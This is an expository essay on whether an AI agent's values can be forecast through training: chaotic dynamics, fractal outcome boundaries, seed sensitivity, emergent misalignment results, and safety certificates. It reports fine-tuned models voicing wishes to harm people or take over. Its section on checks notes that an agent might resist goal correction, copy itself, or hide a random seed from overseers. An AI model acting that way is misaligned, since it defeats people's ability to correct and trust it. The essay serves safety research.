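A training step can shrink or enlarge a small difference between two networks, depending on the curvature of the error function. If the curvature in some direction is h and the learning rate is η, a step of gradient descent multiplies a difference in that direction by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the difference halves. With h = 25, it is multiplied by −1.5, so it grows by half and changes sign. Differences grow whenever h is above 2/η or below zero, so raising the learning rate lowers the positive curvature above which they grow.

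Kwok and colleagues use this argument to derive an exponential upper limit on the distance between two networks. The actual distance can stay well below the limit, for example if the directions of fastest growth keep changing.

At high learning rates, small differences between some networks do grow exponentially. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with about 50,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using all the data at every step so that training involved no randomness. They changed every starting weight by up to 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between the original and altered networks grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 starting points was about 0.68 per step, so differences nearly doubled with each step.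 By the horizon formula, knowing the starting weights a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 10 steps.

At low learning rates, the exponent was zero or negative. The network reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point showed exponential growth, and at 20 it failed to learn. The fastest setting for this network is therefore also an unpredictable one. In a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa compressed each set of weights to a single number and found much the same exponent, which suggests that a forecaster could detect the growth without tracking every weight.

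The two groups' findings are compatible. Kwok and colleagues trained on small random batches with a learning rate that rose and then fell, while Jiménez-González and colleagues used the full dataset and a constant, unusually high rate, and even then the exponential phase was brief. Farid points out that the training rule changes as the data and learning rate change. Strictly defined, a Lyapunov exponent is an average over an unlimited run of one rule, so for most training runs researchers can measure only how fast differences grow over a limited period. It is reasonable to call training "chaotic" in the sense that tiny changes can alter the result, but that alone does not justify the horizon formula.

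### When the outcome itself is uncertain

People who care about an agent's values may not need its exact weights. They may only want to know which of several outcomes training will settle into. Jiménez-González and colleagues give a simple rule with two outcomes:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η(wₜ − wₜ³).

In this example, gradient descent minimizes an error function with minima at w = 1, the original goal, and w = −1, the rival goal, so w is no longer limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, starting at w = 1.7 leads to the original goal, 1.8 leads to the rival, and 2.15 leads back to the original, because large steps overshoot from one side to the other. The ranges of starting values that lead to each goal become arbitrarily narrow as the starting value approaches about 2.236. A small error in the starting value changes the predicted goal only near the edge of one of these ranges.

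Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) described how this kind of uncertainty depends on precision. For small ε, the share of starting points for which an error of size ε could change the final outcome is proportional to ε^β, where β is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the boundary between the outcomes. If the boundary is smooth, β is 1, and measuring ten times more precisely makes the uncertain share ten times smaller. If the boundary is a *fractal*, with fine structure at every scale, its dimension need not be a whole number, and β is less than 1. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems.

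When β is small, knowing the starting point more precisely barely shrinks the uncertain share. With β = 0.1, the starting point must be known 10¹⁰ times more precisely to make that share ten times smaller, as *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) explains. A thousandfold improvement in precision only halves the share. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports a measurement from a model of nerve cells, in which a tenfold reduction takes about 400,000 times the precision.

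Training can produce fractal boundaries too. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) found them between settings, such as learning rates, that let a network train successfully and settings that make it fail. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that they also occur for starting weights in a simple problem, where gradient descent adjusts two lists of numbers so that their product matches a target, with a penalty for large weights. They estimate that a curve capturing the boundary's shape has dimension 1.249 in a two-dimensional space. That gives β of about 0.75, so more precision still helps a good deal. This sensitivity arises near the largest step size that allows convergence, and training is stable at smaller step sizes.

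Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, report a more severe case. They trained a network with only four weights and two hidden units at a learning rate of 2.7. The two units usually became identical or exact opposites, though sometimes the weights grew without limit. Training brings nearly identical units closer together on average, but at some points it pushes them apart, and they may end up as opposites. Starting points that lead to different outcomes are therefore mixed together at every scale, which is called *riddling*. Ly and Gong measured a β of 0.080.

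They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, an image classifier, they grouped the trained networks by which units had stopped contributing, which gave 1,772 different outcomes. β was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude of precision. Flipping the last binary digit of the starting weights changed the outcome about 48% of the time, even on hardware that performs every calculation identically. They describe these results as consistent with riddling but do not claim to have proved that it occurs in deep networks.

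| System | β | Extra precision needed to make the uncertain share ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth boundary | 1 | 10 times |
| Liang and Montúfar's problem with a penalty | about 0.75 | about 21 times |
| Coupled Chialvo neurons | about 0.18 | about 400,000 times |
| Ly and Gong's four-weight network | 0.080 | about 3 × 10¹² times |
| Ly and Gong's image classifier | about 0 | No measured improvement |

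In most of the configurations Ly and Gong tested, lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible again, but the networks then trained less well.

### Different weights can behave alike

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, as the two tiny networks described earlier did before their training step, so an agent's values can be predictable even when its weights are not. In the simplest version of Liang and Montúfar's problem, a tiny change in the starting point can change which two numbers gradient descent reaches, but their product is the same. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, also changes the weights without changing the function.

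To test whether such swaps explained their results, Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers remained, and the networks' internal activity also differed, so they think the two networks had probably learned different functions. In Ly and Gong's main example, two networks with nearly identical starting weights gave different answers on about 2.9% of inputs, and making the starting weights even closer did not reduce this figure. A forecaster who could not predict which of 1,772 outcomes a network would reach could still predict about 97% of its answers from another run's answers.

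Whether 2.9% is reassuring depends on which inputs it includes. In the digit experiment, all errors are about equally bad. But an agent's values may matter most in rare situations. Two agents could agree on 97% of ordinary requests and still disagree on every request that tests their goals. Small differences in training are most likely to affect values when the training data do not determine what the agent should do.

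*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an example of *goal misgeneralisation* in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In new surroundings with red lines and yellow gems, it went to the gems. Going to the line and going to the yellow thing had earned exactly the same reward during training, so nothing in the data favoured the intended goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They attribute the preference for colour to agents learning to detect the goal through one colour channel, and they call the choice of channel arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed could change the preference, and some seeds produced agents that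 behaved quite differently from the rest.

This is direct evidence that chance in training can decide what an agent pursues. It is weaker evidence that *small* differences matter, because a new seed can change all of a network's random starting weights at once. The remedy may also be different training data instead of greater precision. In another game from the 2021 paper, agents learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin had always been, instead of to the coin. They made this mistake less often when their training included more levels with the coin in a random place.

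### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In language models, the most closely watched case of unexpected value change is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw makes it behave badly in many other contexts. Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included statements about wanting to harm people and take over the world.

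Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They then gave each fine-tuned version the beginnings of 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed.

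Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed but not the other, and six with neither. One model had results for only one seed. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the kind of code made no difference.

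| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed | Schreiber and Goldstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (below 0.001) | 4.42 (below 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (below 0.001) | 1.21 (below 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (0.051) | 2.06 (below 0.001) | One seed only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (0.205) | 2.29 (0.010) | One seed only |
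| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (0.192) | 1.00 (below 0.001) | One seed only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | None |

The figures do not support the conclusion that the seed decided whether three of these models became misaligned. In all three, both seeds moved the score in the same direction, and with the first seed, the p-value for Llama-3.1-70B missed the usual threshold of 0.05 by only 0.001. The two results for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differ by 0.95, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 for that difference, so random variation in sampling the completions could easily explain it.

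The clearest difference between seeds may be in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. Its scores moved in opposite directions with different seeds, and the gap of 0.70 is nearly three times its approximate standard error. But the gap is small on a ten-point scale, and with so many models to compare, one such gap could be a coincidence.

Model size and the subject of the training data predicted misalignment better than the seed did. Fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, though that figure comes from 13 models, including GPT-4o. The subject of the data mattered even more than size. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned.

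### Stopping before the change

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model every five steps or so during fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps. They looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended in misalignment, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. *Early stopping* could therefore have prevented most of the harm with little loss in task learning.

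The seed did affect the timing. Qwen3-235B was still acceptable at step 24 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other, so a developer who took the stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late. Testing each run during training avoids this problem. However, the method counts a version as safe if a test with 720 completions finds no significant difference, and such a test can miss a small or rare change.

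Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through training, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. The test measures something close to giving bad medical advice, so there may be little difference between learning the task and becoming misaligned. OpenAI does not release intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance.

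### How many runs a forecast needs

Other results suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour fairly regularly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched different learning schedules for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned overall, and found no strong example. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) report that changing the learning rate and training time mostly moves models along a single line relating behaviour in the trained subject to behaviour elsewhere. These findings fit Kwok and colleagues' observation that pre-trained networks are more stable.

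Small differences in the data may matter more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Developers can at least inspect their data before training and try to base forecasts on it.

Two seeds are too few to show how often chance changes a result. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three, and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. Even three seeds can leave the amount of variation very uncertain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek in three runs. All three reasoned in Greek every time, but two scored about 76% on a set of tests and the third scored 68.7%. From these scores, the standard deviation between seeds could be anywhere from 2.3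 to 27.7 percentage points. The experiment concerns skills rather than values, but it shows that changing the seed can alter one trait of a model without altering another.

Suppose a training procedure produces a misaligned model in one run out of three. Two runs will both look fine 44% of the time, and a developer needs eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If only one run in 20 goes wrong, the developer would need 59 runs.

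## What can be guaranteed when training runs diverge?

A developer who cannot predict where a training run will end may still be able to prove that it stays within certain limits. For example, the toy agent that overcorrects follows the rule wₜ₊₁ = 3.8wₜ(1 − wₜ), where w is the weight on the original goal. Small errors in w grow quickly, so nobody can forecast its path for long. But if w starts at 0.9, it never falls below 0.18.

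To prove this, we can rewrite the rule as wₜ₊₁ = 0.95 − 3.8(wₜ − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so the next w is at most 0.95. In the range from 0.1805 to 0.95, the point farthest from 0.5 is 0.95, which the rule sends to 0.95 − 3.8 × 0.45² = 0.1805. The rule sends every other point in the range to a higher value, so the range is an invariant set.

The agent is guaranteed to choose the original goal whenever that goal offers at least 4.6 times as many units as the rival. This is weaker than a designer might want, because the guarantee does not keep w above one half. The agent's first step takes w from 0.9 to 0.342.

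The method also works when the rule is not known exactly. If the multiplier can be anything from 3.7 to 3.9 and may change at every step, w still never falls below 0.09. With the multiplier fixed at 3.8, noise of up to 0.01 per step lowers the floor to about 0.136. Noise of up to 0.05 removes the floor, because w could then reach 1, which the rule sends to 0.

### Barrier certificates

Guessing an invariant set and checking it by hand is rarely possible with many variables. Control engineers look instead for a *barrier certificate*, a function B that gives every state a number and separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions for systems that move in steps. In the simplest case, there must be three numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that:

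- B(s) ≤ γ for every possible starting state s.
- B(s) ≥ η for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ δ, then B(F(s, e)) ≤ δ for every experience e that the system might meet.

By induction, B never rises above δ, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the overcorrecting agent, B can be the distance of w from 0.56525, the middle of the invariant range. B starts at 0.33475. It is at most 0.38475 inside the range and exceeds 0.38525 whenever w is below 0.18.

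Every safe system has a certificate, since B can be 0 on every state the system can reach and 1 on all others. But no algorithm can always tell whether a certificate exists. For example, the toy agent that carries a program Q and drops its goal if Q halts has a certificate exactly when Q never halts, and whether a program halts is undecidable.

Even for systems without such programs, finding or checking a certificate is hard in general, as *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) notes. It is easier when the rules are polynomial, because a computer can search for a way to write the required inequalities as sums of squares, much as a single square proved the upper limit of 0.95 above.

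For other rules, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. The usual method trains it on sample states, uses a solver to look for violations elsewhere, and repeats until the solver finds none. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) bounds the network's output over whole regions during training, so the training error reaches zero only if the conditions hold everywhere. This method found a valid certificate in every run on 13 test systems, all continuous in time and with at most nine variables.

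Alavi and colleagues handle far larger systems by assuming that the systems are *monotone*, which means that raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. They also assume that raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe. They divide the states into boxes and run a simulator only at the corners, where the worst cases lie. They certified a model of a power grid with 13,659 variables in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator queries. On a model of interacting populations, neither of the two other methods they tested could handle more than two species within 12 hours.

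Neural-network training is not monotone in general. One counterexample is the tiny network described earlier, which multiplies its input by two weights. When both weights start at 1, a training step lowers the first to 0.9, but the same step lowers it to 0.6 if the second weight starts at 2. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the larger system may reach states that the original cannot, and the proof can then fail even though the original is safe.

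### Keeping a network's weights within bounds

Designers can also create an invariant set by changing the training rule. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a trained network and a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on its original task. They compute a box around the current weights in which every setting meets the requirement. Whenever later training moves a weight out of the box, they move it back to the nearest edge. The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method. Even if small changes send two runs to opposite corners of the box, both still meet the requirement.

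Checking a box involves carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once, but the limits become looser as networks get deeper and wider. As a result, the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

A box can also prevent useful learning. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using some examples of that task to shape the box beforehand raised accuracy to 73%.

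A related method predicts which weights training can reach, without restricting training. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute limits on the weights that hold however an adversary changes a given number of training examples. They tested an exact version on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label. For each parameter, some choice of wrong label reached the limit. The exact version took 54 minutes. A faster version took about two seconds, but its limits were 22 times as wide in total.

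| Work | What the guarantee covers | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Smooth systems with known equations | 9 variables |
| Alavi and colleagues | Monotone systems | 13,659 variables |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Weights reachable when some training data change | Exactly, 10 parameters; loosely, small networks or the last layers of larger ones |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Average performance on an earlier task | All of a small digit classifier, or the last layers of larger networks |

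These results fall far short of a guarantee about a language model's values. Even a small language model has about a billion weights, some 70,000 times the number of variables in the power grid, and its training lacks the structure that made the grid manageable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used language models in some tests, but only to turn existing texts into lists of numbers. They kept the language models fixed and certified a single added layer that used these numbers to detect hate speech or judge sentiment.

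Besides size, another problem is that a certificate needs a precise description of the unsafe states, and nobody can specify the weights at which a language model has lost a particular value. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because it can hide bad behaviour in rare situations. For whole language models, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes safety training as highly fragile under fine-tuning, and proposes limiting changes to both the weights and the network's internal activity.

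Designers can instead build the limits in from the start. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network whose structure guarantees, under stated conditions, an invariant set (a set of states the system never leaves once it enters), and demonstrates the method on drone motion. This avoids a demanding check afterwards, but designers still have to specify which states are safe.

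### When differences shrink

Limits narrow the range of w but don't predict its value. A forecaster can predict the value itself again when the system is *contracting*, meaning that any two runs approach each other exponentially fast. The original toy rule, wₜ₊₁ = 0.9wₜ + 0.1eₜ, is contracting because two agents that see the same batches end each step 10% closer together. After 44 batches they differ by less than 0.01, even if one started at 0 and the other at 1. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the starting value. *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) explains that one known run is enough, because every other run converges to it.

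Contraction also limits how much errors about the data can affect the forecast. If the forecaster's batch scores are wrong by up to 0.05, each update is wrong by up to 0.005, and the resulting error in w cannot exceed 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this kind of bound to compare networks trained on slightly different datasets.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) explains that gradient descent with very small steps is contracting exactly when the error function is *strongly convex*. With distance measured in the ordinary way, this means that the function curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl, so it has only one minimum. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) concludes that training on an error function with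 many minima cannot be contracting everywhere.

Contraction within a limited region may be enough for a guarantee. Under the earlier rule, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + 0.5(wₜ − wₜ³), runs can end at either the original goal, w = 1, or the rival, w = −1. But every value between 0.6 and 1.2 moves to a value between 0.79 and 1, and each step shrinks the difference between any two runs in the 0.6 to 1.2 range by at least 4%. A developer who can show that w has entered this range knows that it will settle at the original goal, even though the outcome was very hard to predict from some starting points.

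A contracting system is predictable but not necessarily safe. If every batch scores 0.4, the original toy rule brings every agent to w = 0.4, where each agent favours the rival goal.

### Predicting how often each outcome occurs

When runs diverge, a forecaster can still predict how often each outcome will occur. Suppose w follows the earlier doubling rule, and a tester knows its starting value to within 0.035. After ten steps, the range of possible values has stretched to about 72 times the length of the whole scale, so the tester cannot predict where a particular agent will be. But if the tester simulates 1,000 agents from starting values spread across the original range, about 500 will end up below one half and about 100 below 0.1. Meteorologists call such a set of runs an *ensemble* and use the share of runs with rain as the chance of rain.

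The 1,000 maze agents described earlier were also an ensemble. Counting how many preferred colour and how many preferred shape gives an estimate of how often the same procedure will produce each kind of agent, even if nobody can predict an agent's preference from its seed.

The tally applies to new runs only if the developer keeps the architecture, data, learning-rate schedule, length of training and test the same, and draws the starting weights and batches in the same random way. Suppose the original toy agent's batches score 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so that w eventually hovers around 0.4. If that probability rises to 0.7, w will hover around 0.7, and a developer relying on the old tally will wrongly expect most agents to end below one half. More runs on the old data would not have prevented this error, because the change affects every new run.

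Counting complete runs is also safer than watching one run for a long time. Farid notes that the training rule changes during a run, so the share of time a run spends near some outcome early on may be little help in predicting where it will finish. Complete runs can be compared because they all go through the same schedule.

An ensemble varies the seed and keeps the data fixed. Sosnin and colleagues compute limits that allow the data to vary, but they assume fixed starting weights, a fixed order of examples and fixed training settings. Their guarantee for one seed therefore does not automatically hold for another.

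### Checking and correcting

Weather services update their forecasts every few hours with new observations instead of relying on one set of measurements for a whole month. An agent's developers can update their forecasts in the same way, and they can also adjust the agent.

For example, the overcorrecting rule leaves w unchanged at about 0.737, but a small deviation from that value grows 1.8-fold at each step. Suppose the developers measure w to within 0.01 at regular intervals and move it back to what they believe is 0.737. If they do this every five steps, w stays between 0.53 and 0.89, so the agent never favours the rival goal. If they wait six steps, w can fall to 0.37. Without any correction, the developers can guarantee only that w stays above 0.18.

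The interval between checks must be shorter than the forecast horizon. Errors grow unevenly, so a safe interval must be based on the fastest possible growth, not the average. For example, starting from w = 0.9, an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.1 in three steps. At the average rate, it would take five.

The method works only if the test measures the agent's values accurately. If the test always reads 0.1 too high, the developers will set w to 0.637 while believing it to be 0.737, and two steps later it will be about 0.40. Measurement errors can happen in practice. The fine-tuned medical model described earlier had changed in a way that did not show in its usual answers but appeared when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Repeating the same test more often would not have revealed the change.

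Developers must also still be able to correct the agent when a check finds a problem. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, has a reason to resist changes to its goal. If its goal has already shifted, it would protect the new one and might be able to prevent the correction.

Finally, the agent must not do anything irreversible before the next check. Ordinary training usually meets this condition, since developers can pause a run and restore an earlier version. Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping relied on this. An agent that acts in the world between checks might delete data, send money or copy itself to another computer, and restoring its old weights would not undo any of that. Developers who cannot check often enough can require such actions to wait until the agent passes its next check. A monitor can enforce this rule if the developers have identified every irreversible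 action.

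## What if a forecast is possible in principle but too costly to compute?

A developer who could calculate an agent's whole future would not need to keep checking and correcting the agent. When the agent has fixed memory and known inputs, some procedure can always calculate that future, but it may take too long to run. Only computation is missing if a computer with unlimited speed and memory, given everything anyone knows today, could produce the forecast. Otherwise, the developer lacks information that faster hardware cannot supply.

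### Few bits, many states

An agent with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, because each extra bit doubles the number. Ten bits give 1,024 states, and 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, give 2 × 10⁹⁰. The rule that updates those bits can still fit on a page.

A forecaster who wants to know whether the agent will ever reach a particular state, such as one in which it has dropped its original goal, faces a *reachability* question. If the forecaster has a list of every state and the state that follows, a computer can answer quickly by following the list. If the forecaster has only the short rule, the question is *PSPACE-complete*, as *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) explains. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A problem in this class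 is PSPACE-complete if a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it.

Reachability is in PSPACE because a computer can simulate the agent while storing only its current state and a count of the steps. If an agent with n bits has not reached the state in question after 2ⁿ steps, it has started to repeat itself and never will. The simulation needs little memory, but at a billion steps per second it could take 40 trillion years for an agent with 100 bits.

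*Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) gives a proof that reachability is also as hard as anything in PSPACE. Applied to an agent, the idea is as follows. Take any program M that works within a limited number of memory cells:

1. Write everything about M's current situation as a string of bits, including its memory and its internal state.
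2. Build an agent that stores this string and carries out one step of M at each update. The update rule is short because one step of M changes very little.
3. If M ever answers "yes", set every bit to 1 and leave them all at 1 from then on.
4. Let this all-ones state be the one in which the agent has dropped its goal.

The agent drops its goal exactly when M outputs "yes". A fast method of forecasting every such agent would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

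Some undecidable questions become decidable when small disturbances do not matter, but answering them may still take too much computation. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) considers systems whose states are exact real numbers, for which reachability is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the system is *robust*, which means that any state it can reach under disturbances of every size, however small, can also be reached with no disturbance. Under a stronger condition, which specifies how small a disturbance must be to make no difference, the problem is in PSPACE, and Blanc proves that it is PSPACE-complete for certain classes of system.

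### How certain is the difficulty?

Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems lack fast methods, meaning ones whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A proof would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, called this conjecture the biggest open problem in mathematics.

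Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but related beliefs have turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. He raised it to 96% when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November.

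P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only methods whose time grows as a fixed power of the length n. A method that takes 2 to the power √n steps could still exist. For n = 400, that is about a million steps, whereas 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 10¹²⁰. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that the hardest single finite systems take exponential time to check unless P = PSPACE therefore does not follow.

PSPACE-completeness also describes only the hardest agents in a class. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) makes this point about NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Software now solves many practical examples well, including route planning, so a proof of hardness is a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up. The same may be true of forecasting an agent that nobody designed to be hard to predict.

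### No general shortcut to running a program

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Their *time hierarchy theorem* shows that, for any reasonable time limit T, some problems can be solved in slightly more time than T, but no program can solve them within T.

A similar argument shows that no general method can forecast what programs will do much faster than by running them. Suppose a forecaster could work out what any program will have output after t steps in only about √t steps. A programmer could then write a program that uses the forecaster to predict its own output after a million steps, then outputs something else. The forecast would take about 1,000 steps, so the program would have plenty of time left to make it wrong. An agent with a time limit cannot run a forecaster slower than itself, as the discussion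 of gates showed, but it can run a much faster one.

The time hierarchy theorem also proves that some finite-memory forecasts are intractable, without assuming P ≠ NP. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* adds nested procedure calls to programs with a fixed number of bits, so a program must also store where to return after each call. Deciding whether such a program can reach a given state is then EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. By the theorem, no fast method can solve every case.

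| What the forecaster has to predict | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Reachability, with every state listed | Fast |
| The next t steps, from a short rule that is quick to apply | Time grows as a fixed power of t |
| Reachability for n bits, from a short rule | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with nested procedure calls | EXPTIME-complete, so provably not fast |
| Reachability for exact real numbers | Undecidable |

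Some agents can still be forecast with a shortcut. If every batch scores 0.4, the original toy agent's weight on its original goal after t steps is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, so one short calculation gives the weight after a million steps.

The theorem's limit is also measured in steps of computation rather than days, so a developer can pause an agent, run a copy on the same data and see what happens before the original continues. This forecast takes about as much computation as the run it predicts, but it may be worthwhile for an irreversible change.

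Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues more broadly that for many systems, including very simple ones, nobody can find a later state with much less work than following every step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. One of his examples, rule 30, determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. The rule is simple, but the pattern it produces looks irregular.

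The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems have no shortcut, whereas Wolfram claims that systems without one are common. He relies mainly on computer experiments and a general principle about which systems can perform complex computations, so his claim is harder to test. A simple rule can have a shortcut that is not obvious. In rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours was black at the previous step. If the pattern starts from one black cell, a formula gives the colour of any cell at any later step.

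Kuhn applies a similar idea to AI in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, arguing that complex computations are unpredictable by default, so developers must show that their systems are exceptions. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but even a computation with no shortcut can have properties that are easy to predict. Suppose an agent runs rule 30 and outputs 2 if the middle cell is white and 3 if it is black. Predicting the millionth output may take a million steps of rule 30, but the agent will clearly never output 0.

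### Updates driven by a hidden seed

The agents in these proofs are unusual, but cryptography offers an example in which almost every case is hard. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. It is secure if no feasible calculation can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than guessing.

Suppose the toy agent uses such a generator with a secret seed of 256 bits. At step 1,000 it sets w to 0 if the generator's thousandth bit is 1, and otherwise leaves w unchanged. An observer who has seen the first 999 bits almost certainly has enough information to identify the seed, because hardly any wrong seed would produce the same bits. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds to try. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate the thousandth bit at once.

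The example assumes that secure generators exist, which is unproved and would imply P ≠ NP. Even if they exist, they prevent only some forecasts. The observer can't predict whether w will fall, but can correctly give a probability of one half. A gate can also reject any agent whose code contains such a rule, without predicting what the rule will do. In ordinary training, developers choose the seed and can record it. The problem arises if somebody else holds the seed, or if the agent generates one and hides it.

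### Knowledge and data that do not exist yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because the necessary information is missing. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will discover. Predicting the content of a discovery, he argued, would mean making it now. Popper also held that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

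His argument is stronger against forecasts of an agent's actions than against forecasts of its values. Suppose an agent wants patients to recover, and a trial next year will show whether a new drug works. Nobody can yet predict whether the agent will recommend the drug, but its goal will be the same whatever the trial shows. The argument does apply to values that depend on discoveries, as in Dewey's proposal for an agent that learns which utility function to pursue. Even then, it covers only knowledge that is new to the forecaster. A teacher can often predict what a student will learn because the teacher already knows the material.

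Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple test can predict with certainty whether a very intelligent AI agent will act safely. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty without going through it. If such a test existed, the agent could run it on itself and know the result without deliberating, which contradicts the assumption. They accept that an outsider might predict the agent's behavior by studying its workings in enough detail, and that their argument does not rule out forecasts with high probability. People often make such forecasts about themselves, such as that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

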